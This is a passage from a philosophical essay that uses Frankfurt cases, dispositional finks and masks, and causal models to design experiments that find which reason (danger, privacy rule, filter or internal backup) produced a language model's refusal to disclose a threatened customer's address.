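Fischer adds in a footnote that the agent must do otherwise for the relevant reason, considered as a reason. If deleting the note corrupted the account record, and this led the assistant to print the whole record by mistake, the address would appear on the screen, but the assistant would not have responded to the fact that the customer was safe.

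### From the action to its consequences

People are also responsible for the outcomes of their actions, and sometimes a backup would have produced the same outcome if the person had not acted. Suppose Elizabeth destroys a city with a missile. If she had not launched it, Carla would have launched one with the same effect. Elizabeth's decision may be fully responsive to reasons, but the destruction of the city does not depend on it.

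Fischer and Ravizza therefore test consequences in two stages. Suppose that an agent moves in way B through a mechanism of type M, and that the movement brings about a consequence C through a process of type P. The sequence leading to C is responsive if there is some other way of moving, B*, that meets two conditions:

1. There is a possible situation in which an M-type mechanism operates, the agent has reason to move in way B*, and the agent does so for that reason.
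2. If the agent moved in way B*, a P-type process took place, and no triggering event occurred that did not actually occur, then C would not occur.

The full version also requires that the recognised reasons form an understandable pattern. A triggering event would start a causal chain leading to C, as a lightning strike starts a house fire. Carla's launch is such an event, but it did not happen, so the second condition excludes it. Without it, the city would have survived if Elizabeth had refrained. She is responsible for its destruction.

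In the address example, the model's action is the text it writes, and the consequence is that the person asking never sees the address. The process between them runs from the model to the screen through the shop's filter, which on this run let the refusal through unchanged. Suppose the model had written out the address instead. If the filter's replacement of that text counts as a triggering event, the test excludes the replacement, so the address reaches the screen and the outcome depended on what the model wrote. If it does not count, the filter blocks the address and the outcome did not depend on what the model wrote.

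Fischer and Ravizza's examples support both answers. John sees a child drowning and doesn't bother to help. In *Sharks*, sharks in the water would have eaten him if he had tried. They say that the sharks' noticing him would not be a triggering event, because his jumping in would have triggered it. They conclude that he is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for not trying. In *Penned-In Sharks*, a bad man has shut the sharks in a pen and would have released them. Here they treat the opening of the gate as a triggering event, so John is responsible for the failure.

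Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, rejects the second verdict. He imagines a case where nobody is at the gate, but the pen is so badly built that an excited shark would have rammed it open when John entered the water. John's position seems the same in all three cases, and Clarke says that whether a man or a machine brings about such a change should not affect the judgement. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* sets out an argument that extends the excuse. If John is not responsible in *Sharks*, he is not responsible in *Penned-In Sharks*, and therefore not in *Sloth*, where an intervener would have stopped him from even deciding to help.

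An automatic filter resembles the loose sharks, because the model's own output would trigger it. A human moderator who read every message and deleted any addresses would resemble the man at the gate. It would be very odd if the danger to the customer had kept her address off the screen in a shop with a moderator but not in a shop with a filter.

Clarke also describes a case in which holding a backup fixed still gives the wrong answer. The sharks are loose, but a marine biologist would have lured them into a pen if John had started to swim. John could have saved the child, so he seems responsible for not doing so. Yet if the test excludes the biologist's action as a triggering event, the sharks eat him in the tested scenario. An experiment can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shop's software locks each address and unlocks it automatically when the assistant asks for it. On the original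 run the assistant refused, so the address stayed locked. An experimenter who deletes the note but keeps everything else the same, including the lock, will see no address and may conclude that the danger made no difference. The experimenter should hold fixed only the things that would have restored the refusal, and let the rest of the system respond.

### Where one mechanism ends

This depends on knowing when the same mechanism is operating. Fischer admits that he has no explicit criterion and relies on clear cases, such as the difference between Matthew's quick decision and an overwhelming urge. He says that if people are unsure about responsibility in just those cases where they are unsure about the mechanism, the theory is only as vague as its subject.

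That may be an adequate defence of a theory of blame, but it leaves an experimenter free to choose what counts as the mechanism, and that choice can decide the result. If the mechanism is "refusing because of this note", it cannot operate without the note, so the experimenter has nothing to vary. If the mechanism is the entire product, including the network, the privacy rule and the filter, it refuses whether or not the note is there, so it looks unresponsive to the danger even on a run where the danger produced the refusal.

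The filter is fairly easy to distinguish from the model's usual mechanism, because it is a separate program that acts on finished text and logs whether it replaced anything. The model writes the same answer whether the filter is on or off. If the filter replaces that answer with a refusal, hardly anyone would say that the model has refused by its usual mechanism.

A compensating component inside the network is much harder to classify, because the same training set its weights and those of the components that carry the danger signal, and they all run on every input. Suppose an experimenter blanks out the danger signal and the compensating component brings about the refusal. One could say that the same mechanism is still at work, because training shaped the whole network to refuse such requests, partly by making it tolerant of damage. Similarly, a person who loses their train of thought and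 reaches the same conclusion by another route is still deliberating. One could also say that a different mechanism has taken over, because information about the danger no longer plays a part. On the first view, the network's refusal was not responsive to the danger. On the second, the experimenter must repeat the test with the compensating component held at its original activity, and may then find that the danger produced the refusal.

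The second view is better suited to finding an operative reason because it includes in the mechanism whatever contributed on a particular run, wherever it is located. It therefore treats an idle component the same way as an idle filter. The drawback is that the mechanism's boundary becomes a matter of degree. A component might supply a tenth of the push towards refusal on the original run and all of it once the danger signal is gone, and calling it simply part of the mechanism or simply a backup would be arbitrary.

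McKenna has tried two ways around the problem. In an endnote he mentions a sketch of standards for sameness of mechanism, based on how morally competent people interpret the quality of will in one another's actions. He later proposed that responsiveness belongs to agents and not to mechanisms, which fits ordinary speech, since we say that people consider reasons and act on them. But with Black in place, no reason would have led Jones to do otherwise, so an agent-based theory must explain in what sense Jones is responsive. One answer is that, given a good enough reason, Jones would not have acted *on his own*.

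That answer works for the filter. Without the danger, the filter would have produced the refusal on the screen, so the model would not have refused on its own. The answer doesn't help with the compensating component, because the network, if it counts as an agent at all, refuses on its own whichever of its components produces the refusal.

### Responsiveness among the actual causes

Carolina Sartorio thinks that Fischer and Ravizza have not fully accepted Frankfurt's lesson. If only the actual sequence matters, she argues, then what the mechanism would have done in other situations should not. Her principle is that there is "no difference in freedom without a difference in the causal sequence". *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) presents her example of two killers. Frank shoots his enemy out of revenge, but would have held back had he learned that the man had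 five children who depended on him. Insensitive Frank shoots his own enemy for similar reasons and would have done so regardless. Fischer and Ravizza must say that the two men differ in freedom, although the killings seem to have had the same kinds of causes.

She solves this by counting absences among the causes. Frank shot partly because there were no dependent children, whereas their absence played no part in why Insensitive Frank shot. An agent is then sensitive to reasons if it acts from the right combination of reasons and absences of reasons, all of which are part of what actually happened. On this view, an assistant that responds to danger refuses both because of the threat and because, for example, the customer has not consented to the disclosure.

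The 2022 article objects that this lets in too many causes. Someone who stays at home because there are no good films on would also be staying at home because no violent intruders have driven them out, and there seems to be no principled way to exclude the second cause. The article instead defends Fischer and Ravizza's use of counterfactuals with David Lewis's account of explanation, under which one explains an event by giving information about its causal history. When we learn that Frank was responsive, we learn that the belief that moved him was the kind that evidence can change. Insensitive Frank's belief has the same content but is fixed and perhaps pathological, so the actual causes differed. Black still doesn't explain Jones's choice, because learning about him gives us no information about the states that produced it.

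This seems right about Frank, but the difference is hard to observe, because we usually find out whether a belief is open to evidence by presenting some. The two sides would recommend much the same experiments. But Sartorio's principle suggests that if two runs of a language model differ in their operative reason, their computations must differ too, so a complete record of each run should contain the difference, even when every output is the same.

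Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, also tries to explain responding to reasons without relying on other possible situations. When someone responds to a reason, it is no accident that they did what the reason favoured. Philosophers have usually understood this as a kind of security, meaning that the reason and the action go together across a range of possibilities. On Heering's account, two facts are non-accidentally related if a unified explanation of why both hold does not break down into separate explanations of each. An action is a response to a reason if the reason provides a rational explanation of this unified kind.

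Disclosure would endanger the customer, and the assistant refused. If the assistant was following the privacy rule, these two facts have separate explanations. Her former partner's threats explain the danger, the rule explains the refusal, and it is a coincidence that the assistant refused when disclosure was dangerous. If the assistant acted on the danger, the refusal cannot be explained separately from it. An idle backup is not part of either explanation, so its presence doesn't change them.

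It is less clear that this is a coincidence if the shop adopted its rule because customers are sometimes in danger. That kind of danger then helps explain both why she needed protection and why the assistant protected her. But the shop would have had the rule even if no one had threatened this customer, so the threat against her still does not explain the refusal. The same issue arises constantly with trained models. Developers may train a model to withhold addresses because disclosure can be dangerous, and the model may then withhold them without detecting any danger in the case at hand.

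### Interveners who would help

Neil Levy challenges the assumption that an idle intervener can be ignored. *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual* sets out his main example. Jillian sees a child drowning. She is a good swimmer but has a phobia of deep water. She wrongly believes that she could overcome it and reach the child, but she would panic. Unknown to her, a kind neurosurgeon has implanted a chip that would calm her if she decided to attempt the rescue. She doesn't try, so the chip does nothing and the child drowns.

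With the chip in place, Jillian seems responsible for the child's death, because she would have succeeded if she had tried. Without it, she seems responsible only for not trying. In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy calls the neurosurgeon a Frankfurt enabler, a counterfactual intervener poised to enable an agent to do something. If an intervener who never acts can give Jillian an ability, then one who never acts might take an ability away from Jones. Levy sees no principled reason to count the first intervener and ignore the second. According to Cova and Naar's *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, Levy thinks people inconsistently accept that interveners can add capacities but not that they can remove them. He blames an internalist picture of the mind, on which a person's capacities depend only on what is inside them.

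Ishtiyaque Haji and McKenna reply that only an actual intervention changes what an agent can do. Levy answers that a capacity can depend on features of the environment that are currently inactive. The *User Manual* suggests a compromise that distinguishes an ability from a possibility. If Jillian carried a potion that would suppress her phobia, she would not yet have the ability to save the child, but she could drink the potion, so saving the child would be possible for her. The chip likewise gives her the possibility of saving the child. Possibilities affect what a person has omitted to do, because nobody omits to save someone they had no way of saving. They do not affect what kind of act Jones performed when he voted.

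Fischer's restricted version of Frankfurt's irrelevance principle bears on this dispute, although he developed it in answer to David Widerker, David Palmer and Sartorio, not Levy. The original principle says that facts which do not help explain an action have no bearing on responsibility. A man who breaks a promise for personal gain, knowing that this is wrong, is a counterexample. His knowledge does not explain why he broke the promise, but it makes him more blameworthy. Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, responds by separating how responsible someone is, what they are responsible for, and whether they are responsible for anything at all in the situation. He applies the principle only to the last question.

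The restricted principle is consistent with Jillian's case, because she is responsible for something whether or not the neurosurgeon is present. The neurosurgeon's presence makes her responsible for the death as well as for failing to try. The principle does not refute Levy, who could say that some interveners might remove the capacity to respond to reasons, without which nobody is responsible for anything.

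Levy's argument is compatible with the explanatory claim, though. Whatever made Jillian stay on the beach, perhaps laziness or a wish to keep dry, would have kept her there with or without the chip. Enablers and disablers may change what an agent is able to do, and so what it has failed to do, but this is no evidence that its operative reason was different.

### When duty and self-interest agree

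Moral philosophers have also discussed cases where both the operative reason and the backup are the agent's own motives. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant denied that such an action has moral worth, the credit someone earns by doing the right thing for the right reason. But suppose the shopkeeper also cares about honesty, and either motive alone would have been enough for him to charge that price.

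Richard Henson, in *What Kant Might Have Said* (1979), found two standards of moral worth in Kant. One resembles a battle citation and honours only people who did their duty against opposing inclinations. The other resembles a fitness report. By that standard, the shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth if duty was present and would have been enough by itself, even if self-interest was also present and sufficient.

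To apply the fitness report, one takes away self-interest and sees whether the shopkeeper stays honest, whereas the removal test takes away duty to see whether his honesty disappears. Barbara Herman, in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), objected that staying honest without self-interest is not sufficient. Duty might be strong enough when self-interest is absent but too weak when self-interest opposes it, in which case his honesty depends on the two happening to align. Herman also does not think the action earns credit only if he would have been honest under every temptation. On her view, credit depends on which motive he acted on, so self-interest may be present as long as it did not move him.

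Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), rejects the counterfactual condition. She holds that an action has moral worth when the reasons that motivated it coincide with the reasons that made it right. Her example is a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to rescue strangers, but who would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him at the same moment. His rescue seems no less admirable. This is persuasive about credit for a single action, but anyone planning to rely on him in future would want to know that he would put his dog first.

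Herman and Markovits both make moral worth depend on the operative reason, but neither offers a way to detect it. Henson's experiment gives the investigator one more piece of evidence. To apply it to the assistant, the investigator keeps the note about the threat and removes the privacy rule. This exposes an assistant that only cited the danger, because it will now give out the address. But it does not rule out that the assistant followed the rule and had the danger as a backup.

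| What produced the refusal | Note and rule both present | Note removed | Rule removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger, with the rule in reserve | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Gives the address |
| The rule, with the danger in reserve | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Gives the address |
| The rule, with the danger only cited | Refuses | Refuses | Gives the address | Gives the address |

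The first two assistants give the same answer as each other in every condition. Removing the reasons one at a time and together shows that either would have been enough, but not which one the assistant acted on.

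## Finks, masks and mimics: when testing a disposition misleads

Fischer compared the responsiveness of a mechanism to the fragility of a glass. Fragility is a disposition, a property an object can have without ever displaying it. The removal test on the shop's assistant also looks for a disposition. If the assistant is sensitive to danger, it should give out the address once the note about the threat is gone. This assumes that an object's dispositions match what it would do if their triggers occurred. Most philosophers once accepted this assumption, but many gave it up because of counterexamples that closely resemble the assistant's backups.

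### The live wire and the dead wire

The simple conditional analysis says that an object x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s at t. On this analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if striking it would break it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed this analysis.

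C. B. Martin published a refutation in 1994, using an imaginary device called an electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink is attached to a live wire and makes it dead the moment a conductor touches it. Until then the wire is live, but it would not conduct if a conductor touched it, so it has the disposition although the conditional is false.

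The device can also work the other way, on a dead wire. When it senses that a conductor is about to touch the wire, it makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, so the conditional is true, but the wire is dead and lacks the disposition until the device acts. A fink is anything that removes or creates a disposition in this way, as soon as its trigger occurs.

Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) argues that a fink need not act instantly, because many dispositions take time to produce their response. If the device takes a moment to act, some current flows first, and one might object that the live wire has therefore conducted. But if the response is defined as enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone, an ordinary fast circuit-breaker can be the fink, because it cuts off the process partway through. A language model also produces its answer in many steps, so something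 could interfere after the process has begun.

Choi and Gundersen later defended the simple analysis by denying that the second wire is dead. They say that the wire is disposed to conduct when touched as long as the device is attached. Their defence conflicts with a principle Lewis relied on in 1997, that an object's dispositions depend only on what the object itself is like, given the laws of nature. He imagines a sorcerer who is fond of one glass, identical to the others from its production line. The sorcerer only watches it, much as Black watches Jones, but would cast a spell to make it unbreakable if anyone struck it. The other glasses are fragile, so this one must be fragile too. Lewis makes the same point about Willie, a weak pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who picks on Willie will regret it, but the disposition responsible is his brother's.

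A natural repair is to add that other things must be equal. Schrenk's *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* explains why Martin thought this would fail. Nobody could list every possible interferer, and the only thing they all have in common is that they stop the disposition from showing. The repaired analysis would be circular, because it would define a live wire as one that would conduct when touched, provided nothing made it false that the wire is live.

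### Interference that leaves the disposition alone

Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a kind of interference that, unlike a fink, doesn't change the object. If someone packs a fragile glass in protective material, a blow won't break it, but the packing doesn't alter the glass's structure. Johnston calls this masking. Bird calls the interfering factor an antidote, and one of his examples is a pile of uranium above critical mass. The pile is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction, but when radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism lowers in boron rods that absorb the radiation.

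Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, illustrate the difference between finks and masks with a household fire that is disposed to burn the building down if it gets too hot. A heat detector that sets off sprinklers is a fink, because the water puts out the fire, which removes the disposition. A detector that drops steel plates around the fireplace is a mask, because the fire burns as fiercely as before but cannot spread.

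A mimic produces the behaviour typical of a disposition that the object lacks. An iron cooking pot is not fragile, but it would break if someone attached a grenade with a sensitive detonator and then struck it. Lewis has a similar example, which he credits roughly to Daniel Nolan. When someone strikes a styrofoam dish, it makes a distinctive sound, and the Hater of Styrofoam hears it and comes to tear the dish apart.

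Finks, masks and mimics can all make a removal test misleading. When a fink removes the assistant's sensitivity to danger, or a mask hides it, the output stays the same even though the assistant was sensitive. With a mimic, the output changes even though the assistant was not sensitive, as when a corrupted account record makes it print the address by mistake. Control edits like Rastogi's help guard against mimics but not against finks or masks, because an irrelevant edit should leave the output unchanged whether or not a backup was at work.

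### Keeping the basis in place

Lewis thought that a more careful conditional would succeed. When a fragile glass breaks, the blow and some property of the glass jointly cause the breaking. He calls this property the causal basis of the fragility. His reformed analysis can be put as follows:

A thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if, for some intrinsic property B that x has at t and some later time t′, the following conditional is true. If x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together cause x to give r, and that cause would include every intrinsic property of x that contributes to the response.

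The requirement that x keep B deals with the live wire, which has a property that would make it conduct. If the wire kept that property while a conductor touched it, current would flow. The wire would not keep the property, but the analysis can suppose something that would not happen. The dead wire fails the analysis because it does not yet have such a property at t. B must be intrinsic, because otherwise Willie's having a big brother would make Willie dangerous. It must also be a cause of the response, because otherwise the colour of a glass could be the basis of its fragility.

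The completeness clause covers a subtler case, in which breaking requires two properties and the glass has only one, but would gain the other if someone struck it. The property it already has would be part of the cause of the breaking, yet the glass seems not to be fragile until it has both.

Lewis also explains why one cannot hold everything about the glass fixed. A struck glass that kept its entire intrinsic character would not bend, compress or vibrate, so it would never break. An experimenter can make the same mistake with a language model by deleting the note but keeping all of the network's internal activity as it was. The model will then produce the original refusal every time, however sensitive the network was to the danger.

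Masks defeat the reformed analysis because they leave B in place. However long the packed glass kept its structure after the blow, it would still not break. Lewis did not consider this a serious problem. He thought one could specify the stimulus more precisely, so that a poison is a substance disposed to kill when ingested without its antidote. He thought this description and talk of masks might be just two ways of describing the same cases.

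There are two good objections to that reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is in tension with Lewis's treatment of finks, which relies on the principle that identical glasses have the same dispositions. If the packed glass has only the disposition to break when struck without packing, and lacks the disposition to break when struck, its dispositions differ from those of an identical glass with no packing. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, adds that infinitely many things can mask a disposition, and that ordinary and scientific descriptions never rule them all out. Even a perfectly specific description would not always settle the outcome, because the laws of nature may leave some of it to chance.

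In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser proposes a repair that also covers masks. We suppose that B, the stimulus and the response are "otherwise independent", rather than that the object keeps B. They may depend on one another in only two ways: the stimulus and B interact to bring about the response, and this interaction may change or remove B, as breaking a glass destroys its structure. The sorcerer's spell would make B depend on the stimulus in a further way, and a protective coating that he applied on impact would make the response do so too. Without those extra dependencies, the glass would break, so it counts as fragile in both cases.

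To exclude the pot with the grenade, Schlosser has to require that the stimulus and B bring about the response directly, not through other events. This requirement is hard to apply to a neural network, where the danger can affect the answer only through many intermediate layers. We would have to decide which of those steps belong to the normal route and which are a detour, and that was much of the original problem. Schlosser also accepts that the analysis may not cover everything. Particles that decay spontaneously have no stimulus, though he doubts whether their decay displays a disposition. He also allows that the analysis may only describe dispositions informatively, without reducing them to something simpler.

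Manley and Wasserman drop the single conditional. On their view, an object is disposed to give a response in certain circumstances if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. A packed glass is still fragile because it would break in enough of the cases where someone strikes it, most of which involve no packing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is extremely difficult to say what a proportion of all possible cases means. An experimenter has an easier task, because they can choose a finite set of prompts and count the refusals. But if the shop's filter runs in every trial, the count won't reveal any disposition the filter hides.

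### Does Jones keep the ability to do otherwise?

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara use these ideas to defend PAP. They hold that the ability to do otherwise is a disposition or set of dispositions, and that Black only finks or masks it. Pruss (2013) sets out Fara's version in *The dispositional account of ability, the Principle of Alternate Possibility and compatibilism*. On this version, someone can do a thing in certain circumstances if and only if they are disposed to do it when they try to in those circumstances. According to Franklin's review of *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, Vihvelin holds that we have free will because we have a bundle of dispositions and are in environments without obstacles to them.

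Cohen and Handfield (2007), in *Finking Frankfurt*, explain Smith's argument with characters from *Hamlet*. Laertes is about to stab Hamlet, and Claudius, in the role of Black, has a device in Laertes's brain. Laertes stabs Hamlet of his own accord, but he would have done so whatever he had decided. The simple conditional analysis, which is false, implies that he therefore lacked the ability to refrain. Claudius plays the same role as the sorcerer. The glass is fragile until someone strikes it, and Laertes can likewise refrain for as long as Claudius leaves the device off. Smith concludes that Laertes is responsible and had the ability to do otherwise, so the case is not a counterexample to PAP.

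This reply does not affect Frankfurt's explanatory claim. It also makes sense of the otherwise puzzling idea that something can be true of Laertes himself even though no test on him would reveal it while Claudius is there.

Cohen and Handfield accept the reply for Laertes but argue that it fails for the Willing Addict, another of Frankfurt's characters. Her craving is strong enough to force her to take narcotics if she goes without them for long enough. She never goes without them that long, because she takes them willingly and regularly, perhaps without knowing that she is addicted. She seems responsible for what she does, as Laertes does, but her addiction is part of her, while Claudius's plans are external to Laertes. Cohen and Handfield argue that an object cannot have both a disposition and an intrinsic fink or mask for it. If they are right, her addiction removes her ability to abstain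 rather than masking it, and she is responsible without that ability.

Smith could answer that the addict isn't responsible, but the judgement that she is responsible seems to rest on the same intuition as the judgement about Laertes. He could say that she is responsible because she once chose to become addicted, but Cohen and Handfield reply that she would seem just as responsible if she had been born addicted. Or he could deny that the addiction is part of her in the relevant sense, and treat only the rest of her brain as the agent. But then an unwilling addict, who hates the drug and struggles in vain against the craving, would also have the ability to abstain, and it would be hard to explain why we excuse that addict. Cohen and Handfield conclude that if responsibility requires an ability to do otherwise, that ability is not a disposition, though they do not claim to have refuted PAP.

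*Dispositional Abilities* makes a different objection, that the defence overlooks a distinction between local and global abilities, and argues that dispositions do not vindicate PAP once the distinction is drawn. The case of the Willing Addict is more useful here, because some of the assistant's backups are inside it.

### Can an object contain its own fink?

The argument about the addict depends on a general claim that philosophers dispute. Sungho Choi holds that dispositions have no intrinsic finks or masks. He suggests that people decide whether an object has a disposition partly by considering exact duplicates under the same laws of nature. Duplicates of the sorcerer's glass are clearly fragile when no sorcerer is around. But if a glass instead contains a substance that would toughen it on impact, all its duplicates contain it too, and none is clearly fragile.

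Randolph Clarke disagrees. Kittle (2015) reports two of Clarke's examples in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. In the first, a strong man acquires an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke thinks the man is still strong until he touches it. In the second, Clarke recalls a boyhood game of American football in which he ran clear of the defenders and then dropped the ball. He says that he had the power to score but that his own tendency to drop the ball masked it.

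Choi replies that the same reasoning would lead us to ascribe absurd dispositions to other things. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes other metals rust, but a layer of oxide forms on its surface and protects it. A bird is heavy enough to fall, but it can fly. If the strong man is still strong, then aluminium is disposed to rust and healthy birds are disposed to fall from the sky. Clarke answers that the cases need not all be alike, and Choi asks for a principle that separates them.

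Kittle argues that a disposition has to specify the circumstances as well as the stimulus and response, and that dispositions differ in how reliably the stimulus produces the response. A bird can be disposed to fly in ordinary air and to fall in a vacuum. It would be absurd to say that it is disposed to do both in ordinary air, if each means that it would nearly always do so. The young Clarke is different because scoring is rare. He could be disposed to score even if he succeeded in only 30% of relevant cases, and also disposed to drop the ball if he dropped it in 20%. Choi's own explanation, according to Turyn, is that such a player has a probabilistic disposition to score and that nothing masks it when he fails, just as nothing masks a fair coin's disposition to land tails when it lands heads. Turyn agrees about the football but thinks that some intrinsic states, such as drunkenness, can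 interfere with a person's capacities.

In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Toby Handfield explains why intrinsic finks seem impossible. He says that calling a property a disposition involves a view about what it depends on, and for an intrinsic disposition this includes the object's whole intrinsic state. Adding a protective enchantment to a glass changes that state, so the glass is no longer fragile. Properties such as being triangular are different, since a triangular object that would turn rectangular if anyone started counting its corners is still triangular. Handfield stresses that this is a claim about how we apply the word "disposition", and that there is no physical contest between the fink and the fragility.

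Handfield and Bird apply the idea to people. Joon cannot digest lactose, so he mixes the enzyme lactase into his milk, which masks his intolerance. Jim's body produces lactase, and nobody would say he has an intolerance that is permanently masked. Fara has suggested that an intrinsic mask is possible if it is temporary. If lemons give someone a stomach-ache, drinking a glass of milk first may prevent it that time, but the person still has the disposition. Handfield and Bird are unsure whether milk in the stomach is intrinsic to the person, but they can accept the exception by limiting their argument to interference that is both intrinsic and fairly permanent.

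The answer also depends on which object we mean. Handfield and Bird illustrate this with Bird's uranium. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down. So is the uranium together with the raised rods, though finkishly, because the safety mechanism would lower the rods. But the uranium, rods and mechanism together have no such disposition, assuming the mechanism works.

I think this takes much of the force out of the dispute for an experimenter.

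Both sides can agree about everything that would happen to the toughened glass and still disagree about whether to call it fragile. If the question is about one part of an object, the rest of the object counts as external to that part, so even Choi can say that a fink or mask is present.

Choosing which part of a system to consider is a separate problem. Handfield and Bird discuss Saul, who knows how to add but has a poor memory, forgets to carry, and gives 456 as the sum of 189 and 277. We could say that some component of his brain is disposed to add correctly and that his memory interferes with it, much as a calculator's small display limits what a good processor can do. We could equally consider that component and his memory together, and the combination has a different disposition. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. They think it may have an answer, perhaps based on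 what evolution selected a part to do, but that nobody has yet given one.

### The three backups of the refusal

Part of the shop assistant's sensitivity to danger is a disposition to give out the address when nothing in the prompt indicates danger. Deleting the note is the trigger for this disposition, as a blow is for the glass's fragility. Each backup prevents the assistant from giving out the address, and whether it is a fink or a mask depends on what happens to the sensitivity when the note is deleted.

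| Backup | What happens when the danger is absent | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The model writes the address and the filter replaces it | Mask |
| Privacy rule in the shop's instructions | The rule stops the model from writing the address | Mask outside the network |
| Privacy rule learned in training | The rule stops the model from writing the address | Intrinsic mask for Clarke; no such sensitivity for Choi |
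| Later component | The component brings about the refusal | Intrinsic fink, or part of the disposition itself |

The filter is the clearest case. It changes nothing in the model, which still responds to the absence of danger by writing the address, but it masks that sensitivity on the screen. The product, including the filter, has no disposition to reveal the address, just as the uranium with its safety mechanism has no disposition to melt down. A customer who wants to know whether her address is safe should therefore ask about the whole product, but finding the model's reason requires examining the model itself.

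If the privacy rule is a sentence in the shop's instructions, it is outside the network and lasts only as long as the prompt contains it, so even Choi could call it a mask. If the model learned the rule in training, the rule is in the weights and is as much a part of the network as the addiction is of the addict, so Fara's exception for temporary masks would not apply. Clarke could still say that the model is sensitive to danger and that the rule masks this sensitivity, while Choi and Handfield would say that the network as a whole is simply disposed to refuse.

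The later component is also part of the network, and there are two ways to describe it. It may be an intrinsic fink, which does nothing until the danger signal disappears and then determines the answer, so that the answer stops depending on danger exactly when someone tests whether it does. Or it may be part of a single, robust disposition of the network to refuse requests for addresses.

Lewis describes a case that fits the second possibility. A glass is fragile because of one property, but a blow would instantly replace that property with another that also makes it fragile. The glass would break if struck, so the simple conditional is true. But Lewis points out that the breaking would not display the glass's earlier fragility, because by then it would be fragile in a different way. Likewise, the assistant's refusal after the danger signal disappears may have a different basis from its original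 refusal, even if we attribute both to one disposition.

If the component contributes to refusals on ordinary runs, with the danger signal intact, it looks like part of the normal basis. If it is inactive until the signal disappears, it looks more like a fink. An experimenter can also freeze the component, holding it at the value it had on the original run while deleting the note. Lewis's analysis supposes that the trigger does not remove the basis, and freezing the component makes this true in the experiment. If the model now gives out the address, it was already sensitive to danger and the component was hiding this. If it still refuses, either it was not sensitive or there is another backup.

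How the experimenter removes the danger affects what the test shows. Deleting the note changes the situation but leaves the network intact, while blanking out the danger signal inside the network changes the network itself, which is more like removing part of the glass than striking it. If the network then refuses, this shows what the altered network does, and any conclusion about the intact one needs further argument.

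The classification fails at several points. Running the model changes the activity in the network but never its weights. If the sensitivity consists in the weights, the component leaves it in place and is a mask. If it consists in a pattern of activity, the component may remove it and be a fink. Handfield and Bird accept that some interference is both, as when firefighters soak a building, which makes it less flammable and also interrupts the burning. Interference in a neural network may usually be both, and the choice of label matters little.

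Backups can also be partial. Turyn observes that a lid on a cup of tea keeps in most of the heat, and that bubble wrap may only make a glass less likely to break. A filter may miss one address in ten, and a component may make up for only part of a lost signal. Experimenters would then do better to report how much of the change each backup prevents than to decide whether it counts as a mask.

A more serious limit is that a disposition can be present without having produced what happened. A fragile glass may melt in a house fire, and its fragility then has nothing to do with how it was destroyed. Likewise, the assistant may be sensitive to danger but have refused this particular request because of the privacy rule. As with Fischer and Ravizza's procedure, we can tell which of these caused the refusal only if we know what role the rule played in the original run.

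## Causal models of backups: preemption, overdetermination and idle reasons

In a causal model, we can write an equation for each role the privacy rule might have played in the original run, then work out which experiments would distinguish between those roles.

### Equations and interventions

A structural model is a set of variables, with an equation for each variable that the model explains. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls these variables endogenous. Factors outside the model set the values of the remaining, exogenous variables. A context is one complete assignment of values to the exogenous variables. If no variable influences itself through a loop, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable, which we can find by solving the equations in order. A pass through a language model's layers has no loops, and the random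 draws used in sampling can go into the context.

The equations have a direction. If X = U + Y, then X gets its value from U and Y, but it doesn't follow that forcing X up would change Y. A barometer reading likewise depends on the air pressure, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the pressure.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Deleting a reason from a prompt and overwriting the activity of a network component during a run are both interventions in this sense.

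### Three structures behind one refusal

The shop's assistant needs four variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. D is whether the danger signal is active, A is whether the backup is armed, B is whether the backup acts, and O is whether the system refuses. On the original run D = A = 1, and the system refuses. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the backup could be related to the danger in three ways:

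- Preemption: O = D ∨ B, and B = A ∧ ¬D. The danger produces the refusal, and the backup acts only if the danger signal is missing.
- Overdetermination: O = D ∨ B, and B = A. The danger and the backup both act, and either is enough.
- Idle reason: O = B, and B = A. The danger signal is present, but the refusal doesn't depend on it. This is the assistant that follows the privacy rule and only cites the danger.

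The table gives the value of O on the original run and under four interventions.

| Intervention | Preemption | Overdetermination | Idle reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove D and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove D, with B frozen at its original value | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary removal test, which removes D alone, gives the same result in every column. Removing both D and the backup also gives the same result in every column. If an experimenter disables the danger signal and the backup together and the refusal disappears, this shows that there is no third route to a refusal, but not which of the two produced the original refusal.

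The other two interventions do distinguish the three structures. Removing A changes the output only if the danger was idle. Removing D while freezing B changes it only under preemption, where B was 0 on the original run because D was 1. Removing D would normally raise B to 1, but freezing holds it at 0, so O = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. In the other two structures, B was already 1, so the system still refuses.

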